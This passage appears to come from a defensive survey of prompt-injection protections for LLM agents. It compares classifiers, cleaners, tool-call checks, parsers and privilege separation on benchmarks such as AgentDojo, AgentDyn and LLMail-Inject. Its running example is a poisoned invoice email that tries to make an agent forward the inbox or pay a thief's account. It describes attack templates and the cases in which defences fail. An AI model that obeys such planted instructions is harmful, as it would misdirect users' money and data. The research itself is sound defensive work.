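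The quarantined model's output can also mislead people. If the controller displays a summary of a poisoned email, the summary may contain text meant to persuade the user to copy private data into a website. Willison raised this risk in the original proposal. Tallam and Miller add that a summary may repeat a planted instruction to a human reader, who then carries it out. The reader can usually do more than either model, and no label or type restricts a person's actions. Tallam and Miller recommend checking output before displaying it, but that check can also miss things.

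Finally, the designer may choose the wrong types or policies. Jacob and colleagues needed a lot of testing to find a workable form for bug reports. Tallam and Miller expect policies to become inconsistent and hard to audit in large organisations with hundreds of tools. The DeepMind team also acknowledges that writing and maintaining policies and answering approval requests burdens users.

Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent shows how easily a designer can overlook a route from untrusted text to the privileged model. The agent copies a description of the meeting from the outsider's emails into the user's calendar as an opaque variable. The privileged model can't read the variable, but it can read the calendar, so planted text could reach it when it arranges the next meeting unless the calendar marks such entries as untrusted. Their test wouldn't detect this, because each exchange ends once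 the agent has booked the meeting. Dongol models a reported attack of this kind on ChatGPT, in which planted text entered its long-term memory and affected later conversations.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) detects some mistakes before the agent acts. It converts CaMeL's plan into a diagram of possible states and checks every path against the rules. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as an example and tries to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans, and it can only enforce rules that someone has written.

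### The two invoices under each design

Version A, in which the email asks the agent to forward the whole inbox, fails against all these designs because the quarantined model can't send email and the request never reaches the privileged model. Whether Version B succeeds, in which the invoice carries a thief's account number, depends on the details.

| Design | Version B | Genuine invoice |
|---|---|---|
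| Dual-LLM pattern | Pays the thief | Paid |
| Typed message, account number as an integer | Pays the thief | Paid |
| Typed message, payee from a saved list | Cannot name the thief's account | Paid if the plumber is on the list |
| CaMeL without policies | Pays the thief | Paid |
| CaMeL, no untrusted payee or sum | Blocked | Blocked unless the user approves |

The last row applies a sample rule from Nikolaou and colleagues, which forbids a payment if untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount. In this task both come from the email, so the rule blocks payment of every invoice, genuine or fraudulent. Asking the user to approve the payment lets the agent complete the task, but the protection then depends on the user checking the account number.

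A saved list of payees handles version B better. If the typed message can only select a payee from that list, an attacker can't supply a new account number. A CaMeL policy could also block new account numbers by checking the extracted number against the list. An attacker could still inflate the sum or cause a payment to the wrong saved payee, and the user would have to add a new plumber by hand.

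### Is the lost utility acceptable?

Hu and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind typed messages, argue that these designs give up too much. A fixed plan suits tasks with predictable steps, but a programmer fixing a bug has to change the plan depending on which tests fail. Typed messages allow such changes, but someone has to design a new message format for each kind of task, and the format may leave out a detail the task needs.

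Hu and colleagues' alternative, Twin Agent, lets the quarantined model send short hints in free text. With a limit of 100 characters and a detector that screens each hint, it fixed 62.5% of the bugs in their test, about as many as the undefended agent. But 100 characters can carry about 650 bits, enough for an instruction, compared with 7 bits for a review in the shopping example. They rely on short injections rarely persuading a strong model, and say they offer no formal guarantee. An attack tailored to the design succeeded in 11 of 232 runs.

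Defenders of strict separation reply that the restriction is deliberate. In a 2025 paper quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They therefore ask what useful agents people can build within limits, and propose designs that restrict an agent's ability to perform arbitrary tasks.

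Foerster and colleagues instead reply that a fixed plan can cover more than it seems to. Their plans for computer tasks contain about 40 branches on average, and roughly half of the steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses. Even so, their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. More branches also cannot help when the untrusted text specifies the task, as when a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests.

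The objection is therefore stronger for open-ended work than for narrow tasks. To pay an invoice, an agent needs a payee, an amount and perhaps a date, so it loses little if it receives nothing else from the email. An agent that debugs software or answers varied emails loses much more, and its builder may have to accept a less restrictive design without a guarantee.

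## Benchmark tests of runtime guardrails

When a fixed plan or a typed message would discard too much, builders usually let the model read the whole email and add runtime guardrails. None of these guardrails provides the kind of guarantee that a typed parser does, so the evidence for each comes from tests.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier is a small model that scores how likely each text is to contain an injection. The program blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Many tests include two open classifiers, PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2. *RAISED* (2026) describes a set-up in which the program runs Prompt Guard 2 on every new tool result and replaces the whole of any flagged result with a notice that the data has been omitted.

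A classifier with a low threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this trade-off for 15 classifiers on the kind of text they would screen inside an agent. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without a model, which produced 339 harmless tool results. To collect injected results, Liu planted AgentDojo's attacks in the simulated applications, repeated the calls, and counted a result as injected if it differed from the clean one.

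At its default threshold, PIGuard caught just under three quarters of the injections but flagged 20% of the harmless results mixed in with them. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of the injections. One harmless result that received the maximum score was a bank's confirmation of a password change.

A default threshold can also be too high. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 ranked attacks above harmless text more reliably than PIGuard (an area under the curve of 0.93 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but at its default threshold it caught only 13.6% of the attacks.

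The table gives Liu's results for four of the classifiers. The false alarms come from runs without an attack, and a task counts as blocked if the classifier flags any of the task's tool results. τ-bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and BIPIA is an older collection of injections in emails, tables and code.

| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at default threshold | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught at 1% false positives: AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
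|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A classifier with a false positive rate of 1% still produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one tool result in a thousand contains an injection, and the classifier catches 82% of injections. Out of 100,000 results, it would flag 82 attacks and 999 harmless texts, so only about one alarm in thirteen would be real.

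PIGuard leads on BIPIA because its published training data includes 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. This overlap weakens the conclusion of Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025), which tested ten versions of open-source detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables and judged PIGuard the best. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables, but the published precision and recall imply that it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless examples, which Mozilla.ai took from a general collection of prompts.

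The form of the training text seems to matter more than the particular attacks in it. Liu's τ-bench test used 62 attacks, 53 of which appeared as short prompts in PIGuard's training data. PIGuard caught 52% of the tool results containing those attacks and 56% of the tool results containing the others. The Horizon-Labs classifier did best on both agent benchmarks. Its training data included tool responses with planted instructions, although Liu found no overlap between that data and either benchmark.

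Some companies offer hosted screening services that check each text the program sends them. There is little public evidence about these services, and Liu left them out because they are closed. *ContextLure* (2026) reports that one such service, Lakera Guard, lowered an attack's success rate on AgentDojo from 44.6% to 16.5%, while a separate injection detector lowered it to 6.2%.

An ordinary LLM can also act as a classifier if the program prompts it for a verdict. The wording of the prompt then works much like a threshold. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin tried four wordings on about 10,000 texts. The detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate rose with it from 1.4% to 18.9%.

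In version A of the invoice attack, the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, so a classifier has suspicious text to detect. Version B contains only an ordinary invoice with the thief's account number. No threshold can separate it from a genuine invoice, because the classifier has no information about which account is the plumber's. Lowering the threshold would only block more genuine invoices.

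### Markers and reminders

Markers and reminders are easy to add. They leave the email intact and block nothing, but are meant to change how the model treats the email. Spotlighting puts special delimiters around tool results so that the model can recognise them as untrusted data. Repeating the request, also known as the sandwich defence, adds the user's request again after each tool result, so the model reads it just before its next decision.

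*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) tested two defences, delimiters and repeating the request, on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 and four fixed attacks. It counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of the four attacks worked. The attack success rate was 54.5% without a defence, 51.5% with delimiters and 29.9% with the repeated request. Repeating the request also raised utility under attack from 64% to 76%.

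This ranking does not hold in every benchmark. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) used longer tasks in *AgentDyn* and found Spotlighting more effective than repeating the request. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 11.9% to 3.8%, while repeating the request lowered it only to 11.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded slightly more often when the program repeated the request.

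These tests mostly resemble version A. The best evidence on cases like version B comes from *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon. In its 90 cases, the planted text tries to change a decision within the user's own task. In one case, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and tells it to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record supports a refund of $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in their evidence.

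Each case has up to six kinds of planted text aimed at the same harm. One directly requests the harmful outcome, and the others support it with a false claim about a rule, a consequence, the available options, the meaning of a record or the current facts. Across five models, 17.0% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 15.6% with Spotlighting and 10.4% with the repeated request.

The repeated request may have helped because it named the record that the agent should trust. A user who only asks the agent to pay the plumber names no such record, so the agent in version B has nothing to check the account number against. Attack success rates for version B would therefore probably be higher than the benchmark's. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases on purpose. They would class a false account number as misinformation if the user relies on the invoice for it, and misinformation normally takes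 independent evidence to detect.

Spotlighting sometimes made false claims more effective. GLM-5, one of the models tested, accepted false readings of a record in 7.1% of runs without a defence and in 18.6% with Spotlighting. This result covers only one model and one kind of claim.

### Cleaners

A cleaner removes the suspicious passage and lets the agent read the rest. PromptArmor does this with an ordinary LLM:

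1. The program gives the LLM a tool result and a prompt asking whether it contains an injection.
2. If so, the LLM copies out the planted passage.
3. The program finds the passage in the original text, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it.
4. The agent reads what remains.

In version A, the agent can therefore still pay the plumber after the program deletes the request to forward the inbox. A classifier that blocks the whole email would stop both the attack and the payment.

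Shi and colleagues found that no attack on AgentDojo succeeded when GPT-4.1 was the cleaner, and utility under attack rose from 64% to 72%. The cleaner missed 0.13% of injected results and flagged 0.56% of clean ones. When GPT-4.1 was itself the agent and had no defence, over half of the attacks succeeded. An LLM may therefore recognise an injection reliably when that is its only job, even if it would follow the same text while doing another task.

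The defence's accuracy depends heavily on the cleaner's model and prompt. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injected results. When Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its prompt, it missed 16%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.06% to 11%. The smallest model they tried, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of clean results. When it reasoned first, it instead missed 76% of injected ones. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family made almost no errors. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the good results, since a test on GPT-4.1 found signs of it in only 3.5% of AgentDojo's samples.

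CommandSans uses a smaller model and works on individual tokens, so it can remove smaller pieces of text. It was the only one of the 41 defences Wang and colleagues surveyed that worked at the token level. Most of the others acted on whole messages or contexts, or made a general distinction between instructions and data.

Version B is difficult for all cleaners because the only harmful text in the email is the thief's account number. Removing the number keeps the money from the thief but also leaves the agent unable to pay. Shi and colleagues don't claim to cover this case, since they define prompt injection as planted instructions that hijack the agent's actions.

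Zhang and colleagues found that the cleaner from DRIFT, a larger system, stopped direct requests for a harmful outcome more effectively than false claims about the current facts. The cleaner uses an LLM to mask instructions that conflict with the user's request. It reduced the success rate of direct requests from 15.0% to 2.4%, but that of false claims only from 18.6% to 12.1%. On the two models examined in detail, it fully removed about 80% of the direct requests but only about 30% of the false claims about facts or the meaning of a record. Agents followed the remaining false claims about as often as they had without a defence.

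The gap remained when the researchers rewrote the attacks to look less suspicious, so it does not depend only on the original wording. The cleaner did little harm to ordinary work, and agents using it completed 98% of tasks when not under attack. Of the tested defences that preserved at least 90% benign utility, it had the lowest overall attack success rate, at 6.6%.

### Tool-call checks

Tool-call checks examine the action an agent is about to take, not the wording of an email. In the simplest, ToolFilter, an LLM reads the user's request before the agent starts and selects the tools the request seems to need. The agent can use only those tools. Like any restriction on permissions, this stops version A but not version B, which needs only the payment tool.

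*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure with an electricity bill. The bill contains a planted request for an extra payment to another account, and ToolFilter does not block the payment because paying the bill uses the same tool.

TaskShield instead has an LLM judge whether each proposed call serves the user's request. It should stop the agent from forwarding the inbox, but probably not from paying the plumber's invoice, because the user wanted the invoice paid. Judging every call also slows the agent, which took three times as long with TaskShield in tests by Wang and colleagues.

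Off-the-shelf judge models may be bad at checking function calls. Mozilla.ai used two, neither designed for this task, to judge whether each of about 13,000 function calls was relevant, had enough parameters and used an existing tool. Their F1 scores were 0.09 and 0.38, where 1 is perfect. Giving the weaker model three worked examples raised its score to 0.5, but its verdicts on the same calls varied considerably from run to run.

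MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request masked, and checks whether both runs produce the same tool call. If they do, the call probably comes from the tool result and not from the user, so MELON blocks it. In version A, the masked agent would still try to forward the inbox. In version B, an ordinary invoice probably wouldn't make the masked agent pay anyone, so MELON would allow the payment. If the invoice did prompt a payment in the masked run, MELON would block payments for genuine invoices too. In Wang and colleagues' test, the second run roughly doubled the time and input tokens.

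### Written policies and toolkits

Progent checks each tool call against a policy that lists the permitted tools and parameter values. An LLM can write the policy from the user's request and update it as results arrive. AgentSpec, which *NOMOS* (2026) cites among earlier work on enforcing policies, provides customisable rules that software applies while the agent runs. A developer could write a rule requiring approval for every payment to a new account.

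That rule would catch version B, unlike most policies an LLM derives from the request alone. The request "pay the plumber" doesn't specify which account number to permit. If the LLM takes the number from the email, it may permit the thief's account.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, Progent reduced the attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, while benign utility fell from 95% to 75%. In their closer analysis of two models, Progent blocked 8 of the 116 harmful calls that the agents attempted. All 8 blocks came from rules about parameter values. The list of permitted tools blocked none, because each harmful call used a tool that the task needed.

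Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on AgentPI, their own benchmark of tasks that depend on what the agent reads. Progent and MELON stopped almost all attacks that made the agent use an unauthorised tool, but did little better than no defence against attacks that changed a parameter. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer than 30% of tasks when there was no attack. It ran about 20% faster than the undefended agent, but only because it ended so many tasks early.

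Rules written in advance work best for actions that are dangerous in almost any context. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system with 170 rules for actions such as deleting files, running shell commands and sending data over a network. The system gave the expected verdict on 95.0% of 300 scenarios that Yang had written. It reached 96.7% on another 630, but only after Yang had patched the rules, so that figure does not measure performance on unseen cases. The system can also apply rules to a sequence of actions, but a rule for recognising destructive commands cannot be used to check who owns a bank account.

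Toolkits let developers combine several of these parts. In NeMo Guardrails, developers can put checks, called "rails", on a model's input, output and tool calls. A rail may use a list of keywords or an LLM's verdict. Meta's LlamaFirewall includes scanners and can run one of them, Prompt Guard 2, on tool results before the agent reads them. A toolkit makes the checks easier to manage, but the protection still depends on which checks the developer chooses. Neither toolkit can recognise version B unless the developer adds a trustworthy record of account numbers.

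### ARGUS and its comparison with eight defences

ARGUS, which Weng and colleagues introduced in May 2026, tries to judge the evidence behind each action. As the agent works, the program keeps a graph of what the agent read and did and how each item led to the next. It audits any call that would change something, such as a payment:

1. When a tool result arrives, an LLM divides it into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous.
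2. When the agent proposes a call, another LLM step traces each parameter back to the passages that support it.
3. If any support is anomalous, a check asks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same value.
4. A final check compares the whole call with limits drawn from the user's request.
5. If a check fails, the program blocks the call and gives the agent a hint for trying again.

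Anomalous passages stay visible to the agent, since they may contain useful information, but they cannot justify an action.

Weng and colleagues built AgentLure, a benchmark of 40 tasks with 8 attacks each, to compare ARGUS with other defences. The user requests leave details open, such as the sum on a bill, and the planted text fits its surroundings. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, which is now an old and weak model. The comparison includes InjecGuard, since renamed PIGuard, and ACE, which commits the agent to an abstract plan made from the user's request. It also includes DRIFT, tested here as a full system with a plan and a checklist of parameters as well as its cleaner.

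| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Tokens used (no defence = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | 1.00 |
| Delimiters | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% | 0.96 |
| Warning in the prompt | 33.1% | 90.0% | 40.0% | 0.95 |
| Repeated request | 18.8% | 75.0% | 22.8% | 14.11 |
| InjecGuard | 12.8% | 90.0% | 28.1% | 1.56 |
| ACE | 11.6% | 80.0% | 35.3% | 1.26 |
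| ToolFilter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 0.81 |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 2.88 |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 1.24 |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 1.27 |

ARGUS has the best balance of security and benign utility. With ARGUS, the agent completed two fewer of the 40 unattacked tasks than it did undefended, a difference of 5 percentage points. MELON stopped more attacks than ARGUS, but with it the agent completed only about one in nine tasks under attack. No defence did much to help the agent finish tasks under attack, and it finished slightly fewer with ARGUS than with no defence.

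The fourteenfold increase from repeating the request is surprising. Wang and colleagues measured only about 7% more input tokens with the same method, so the larger increase is probably specific to this set-up.

Weng and colleagues designed both ARGUS and the AgentLure benchmark, so the benchmark may favour ARGUS. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, which used other models, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 17.0% to 9.8% and benign utility from 95% to 79%. Successful attacks fell by about 40% in this test, compared with 87% on AgentLure.

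Most of ARGUS's protection comes from an LLM labelling suspicious passages, so ARGUS, like PromptArmor, depends heavily on the LLM noticing that something is wrong. When Weng and colleagues removed the labelling step, the attack success rate rose from 3.8% to 25.0%. In version A, the request to forward the inbox would look suspicious and exceed what the user asked for. In version B, the LLM would probably accept the account number as ordinary invoice data, and ARGUS would then treat it as justification for paying the thief.

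### Over-blocking

A defence over-blocks when it stops work that the user wanted. AgentDojo can miss this problem because, by Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. The benchmark also contains few helpful instructions from third parties.

AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, with 560 cases that include an attack. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and every one requires replanning and contains at least one helpful instruction. A checkout page might include an instruction to log in first, and the shop might email a login code. An agent that ignores the page, or whose email tool is blocked by a filter, cannot finish the purchase.

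The table shows the results with GPT-4o. Li and colleagues chose older models because newer ones were probably exposed to the benchmark's attack during training. The last column shows what Yu and colleagues call risk, the number of successful attacks per 100 tasks completed under attack.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Successful attacks per 100 completed tasks |
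|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 68 |
| Repeated request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% | 56 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% | 53 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% | 131 |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 114 |
| ToolFilter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 86 |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 29 |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% | 3 |

PIGuard, ToolFilter and Progent had low attack success rates, but they also made the agent fail over 80% of the tasks it could complete without a defence. PIGuard and ToolFilter allowed more successful attacks per completed task than occurred without a defence, although PIGuard's ratio is based on only a handful of runs.

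The three defences failed for different reasons. PIGuard could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. At the start, ToolFilter removed tools that the agent needed later. Progent's policies became less accurate with AgentDyn's larger sets of tools, and its errors accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

Prompt Guard 2 caused no such loss of utility without an attack, but utility fell to 20.8% when attacks were present, and the attack success rate was still 27.2%. The program discarded a whole tool result whenever the classifier flagged it, and these results often contained information that the task needed. A cleaner would avoid part of this loss by removing only the planted passage.

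DRIFT had the best ratio but still lost almost half of the benign utility. *AgentDyn*'s first author, Hao Li, also led the development of DRIFT and PIGuard, so the benchmark did not favour all of his own defences. The benchmark is small, so a difference of one or two tasks, such as that between Spotlighting and no defence, means little.

Over-blocking also varies with the benchmark. InjecGuard preserved 90% benign utility on AgentLure, but the same classifier, tested under its newer name, preserved only 10% on AgentDyn, where every task includes useful instructions. ToolFilter preserved 65% on AgentLure and 8% on AgentDyn. A builder therefore has to know how often the agent will need to follow instructions it finds while working. An agent that only pays invoices from known suppliers may rarely need to, but a coding agent may need to in every task.

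### What fixed attacks can and cannot show

All the attack success rates above come from fixed attacks. Every defence in a test faces the same inputs, so differences in the results reflect the defences and not the attackers' skill. This makes fixed attacks useful for finding out which part of a system works. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that adding DRIFT's plan and checklist to its cleaner stopped no more attacks but lowered benign utility from 98% to 89%.

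The comparison may not hold for other inputs. Across Liu's 15 classifiers, the rankings by detection on BIPIA and AgentDojo were essentially uncorrelated (0.01). Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance with only 15 classifiers.

A fixed attack's success rate is a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve, because an attacker can always reuse an attack that works. A low rate may only mean that the defence handles familiar wording well. PromptArmor's 0% applies to four published attack templates, and an attacker who studies the defence could write something else. Liu therefore describes the classifiers' detection rates as upper bounds. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated search to improve the planted text, while tests of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

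False alarms on harmless text do not depend on the attacker, so a builder can measure them before deployment by replaying the agent's own harmless tool results through the guardrail and counting how many tasks it would have blocked. Liu found that the classifiers' ranking by false positive rate was fairly stable between AgentDojo and τ-bench (a correlation of 0.67), but that false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict those on tool results.

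## Benchmark tests of parsers run by a language model

A guardrail has to recognise harmful content in a tool result, whereas a parser function only has to recognise the data the task needs. With the typed parsers described earlier, a designer decides in advance which data each kind of task needs. With a looser kind of parser, a language model decides this, and the values can be text. Such a parser is easy to add to an existing agent but, like a guardrail, offers no guarantee.

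### ParseData and CheckTool

Yu and colleagues start from the observation that tools often return more than the agent needs. An agent that wants someone's email address may receive the whole contact record, including a comments field where an attacker has planted text. Their ParseData module removes the surplus. With the plumber's invoice, it would work like this:

1. When the agent proposes to fetch the email, the program asks the model what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. The model might list an account number made of digits and a sum of money.
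2. The program fetches the email and gives it to the model in a separate prompt, together with the list. The prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions in the email, copy out the listed values and write "None" for any it can't find.
3. The agent receives these values instead of the email.

The model writes the list before it reads the email, so text in the email cannot add an item to it.

ParseData helps little when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise, because the listed item is then the whole body of the email, including anything an attacker planted there. Yu and colleagues added CheckTool for such texts. The program shows the text to the model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If it doesn't, the text passes unchanged. Otherwise, the program either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the words that triggered the call. CheckTool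 detects attacks much as MELON does, but it can then clean the text as PromptArmor does.

In version A of the invoice attack, the request to forward the inbox is not on the list, so ParseData should drop it. If the agent had asked for the full email, the forwarding request would probably trigger a tool call and CheckTool would remove it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Yu and colleagues tested both modules on AgentDojo with three open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. They used three fixed attacks: a plain planted request, one telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and one disguised as an important message from the user. Their percentages match the 949 pairs of user task and attacker goal in the version of the benchmark that *SecOPD* (2026) describes. Each defence therefore faced 2,847 attacked runs and 97 unattacked runs per model.

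With gpt-oss-120b, ParseData followed by CheckTool lowered the average attack success rate from 7.93% to 0.19% and benign utility from 61.9% to 48.5%. These averages, like those in the table, include the unattacked runs as a fourth attack with a success rate of zero. Across the three real attacks, the rate fell from 10.6% to 0.25%, or from 301 successes to 7. In the table, "ASR" is the attack success rate and "BU" is benign utility, both in per cent.

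| Defence | gpt-oss ASR | gpt-oss BU | Llama ASR | Llama BU | Qwen ASR | Qwen BU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 61.9 | 14.0 | 49.5 | 13.8 | 83.5 |
| ToolFilter | 2.3 | 64.9 | 3.1 | 44.3 | 3.4 | 72.2 |
| ParseData | 2.3 | 54.6 | 2.1 | 38.1 | 1.0 | 63.9 |
| ParseData with full history | 1.7 | 52.6 | 2.1 | 25.8 | 0.9 | 72.2 |
| CheckTool | 1.2 | 53.6 | 1.5 | 33.0 | 1.3 | 42.3 |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | 0.25 | 48.5 | 0.46 | 28.9 | 0.14 | 45.4 |
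| CheckTool, then ParseData | 0.14 | 44.3 | 0.32 | 27.8 | 0 | 37.1 |

Without a defence, the disguised message accounts for most of the successful attacks. It worked in 26.5% of runs with gpt-oss-120b, while the other two attacks worked in 2% to 3%. ParseData followed by CheckTool cut the disguised message's success rate to 0.5%.

Together, ParseData and CheckTool did about as well as two independent layers would. With gpt-oss-120b, 301 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, 66 against ParseData alone and 33 against CheckTool alone. If the two modules missed attacks independently, about 7 would succeed against both (301 × 66/301 × 33/301). Yu and colleagues found 7 with ParseData first and 4 with CheckTool first. Across all three models, the same calculation predicts about 16 successes, and the two orders produced 24 and 13. This is better than one might expect from two modules that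 run on the same model, perhaps because one selects data and the other looks for tool calls. But the tests used three attack templates, none written to defeat either module.

The order of the modules seems to matter less than the published percentages suggest. Yu and colleagues report that putting CheckTool first lowers gpt-oss-120b's attack success rate by 42%, but this is a drop from only 7 successes to 4. The model also completed four fewer unattacked tasks in that order. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a margin of about 5 percentage points, or roughly five tasks, for GPT-4o's benign utility on the same benchmark. The largest gap between the orders was eight tasks, with Qwen. CheckTool may do more damage when it comes first because a whole tool result contains more harmless text that could trigger a call than a short extract does.

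### What parsing costs in completed tasks

Qwen's completion of unattacked tasks fell the most, from 81 of 97 without a defence to 44 with ParseData followed by CheckTool. CheckTool probably caused most of this drop, since Qwen completed only 41 tasks with CheckTool alone. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen, which reasons at length before answering, often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and removed information that the task needed.

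ParseData has a different weakness. The model may ask for too little or extract the wrong item, and the agent can't check the original. With the full conversation given to the parser, Qwen completed eight more tasks and Llama completed twelve fewer. Yu and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoners make better use of the context, while it confuses weaker ones. They expect ParseData to improve as models do, and CheckTool to need more work. This is plausible, but three models that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for it.

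ParseData alone is not clearly better than ToolFilter. With gpt-oss-120b, 66 attacks succeeded against ParseData and 65 against ToolFilter, but the agent completed ten more unattacked tasks with ToolFilter. With Qwen and the full history, ParseData matched ToolFilter on unattacked tasks and let through about a quarter as many attacks.

In several cases the defended agents appeared to work better under attack than without one. When CheckTool ran first, Qwen completed 37% of tasks without an attack and about 50% with one. Yu and colleagues say the extra processing causes mistakes in ordinary runs but protects the agent during attacks. That might explain why utility falls less than it would without a defence, but not why it rises. The mix of tasks may be responsible for the rise. Workspace tasks make up 41% of the unattacked runs but 59% of the attacked ones, so a parser that works well on those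 tasks will score higher under attack even if the attack makes no difference.

Another flaw in AgentDojo has the opposite effect. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the planted text sometimes overwrites information that the task needs, such as the sum on a bill, so no parser can extract it. After they corrected these cases and some overly strict scoring rules, the undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

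### Similar designs that kept more utility

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also makes the agent declare which fields it wants before it sees a tool result. An isolated worker agent then reads the result and fills in the fields. The worker can call further tools, but a validator must first approve any call that would change something. The validator is a language model that sees the user's request and a list of earlier calls, but no tool results. If it rejects a call, a cleaner removes passages that look like instructions and the worker tries again.

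On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, this system lowered the attack success rate from 30.7% to 0.8%, while benign utility stayed at about 64%. Isolation provided most of the security. Without the validator and cleaner, the attack success rate was only 2.2%, but benign utility fell to 56%. When Wen and colleagues instead cleaned every tool result, the attack success rate fell to 0.2% and benign utility to 51%.

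That last variant loses utility much as CheckTool does. The full system cleans text only after the validator has refused a call, so most harmless results pass through uncleaned. CheckTool examines every result, which gives it many more chances to remove something useful. This may be why AgentSys loses so little utility, although the two teams tested different models. AgentSys also used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

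Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which a model that knows the user's task rewrites each tool result to remove the suspected injection. With GPT-4o, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and benign utility fell from 83% to 74%. They concluded that the benchmark's fixed attacks are too weak to distinguish between good defences. The difference between attack success rates of 0.25% and 0.14% should therefore matter little to a builder choosing a parser.

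### The OpenClaw experiment

ParseData returns its output to an agent that still has all its tools. Cheng and Tsao combined parsing with privilege separation. They took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people wrote emails designed to hijack an email assistant. Filtering and removing duplicates left 22,899 emails that had worked in the contest. They tested each one on a single agent that ran OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on the OpenClaw platform, and 649, or 2.83%, made it send an unauthorised email.

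Cheng and Tsao then tested three defences on those 649 attacks:

- **JSON formatting.** One agent reads the emails and keeps the tool for sending email, but must write its summary as JSON, a text format with named fields. The fields are the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.
- **Two agents.** A reader summarises the emails in ordinary prose but cannot send any. An actor can send email but sees only the summary.
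- **Both.** The reader writes its summary as JSON and passes it to the actor.

The JSON designs also include a validator, a short program that searches each summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases. In the experiment it only logged what it found and let every summary through.

| User's task | Attacks | Successes, JSON formatting | Successes, two agents | Successes, both |
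|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise 2 emails | 149 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Summarise 10 emails | 211 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer a question from retrieved emails | 116 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer a question; attacker wants a confidential figure | 173 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 (0%) |

JSON formatting was weak on its own because it applied only to the summary. The agent that read the planted text could still call the tool to send email.

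Cheng and Tsao describe the two-agent defence as structural because the actor never receives the raw email. But planted content reached 63.7% of the summaries in the combined design, or about 413 of 649. The software prevented the reader from sending email, but the actor could send it, and the software did not guarantee that the actor would ignore what the reader passed on. The 0% result therefore depends partly on how gpt-5-mini responded to planted content in a summary. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that the defence would weaken if an attacker found a way to put workable instructions into the JSON fields.

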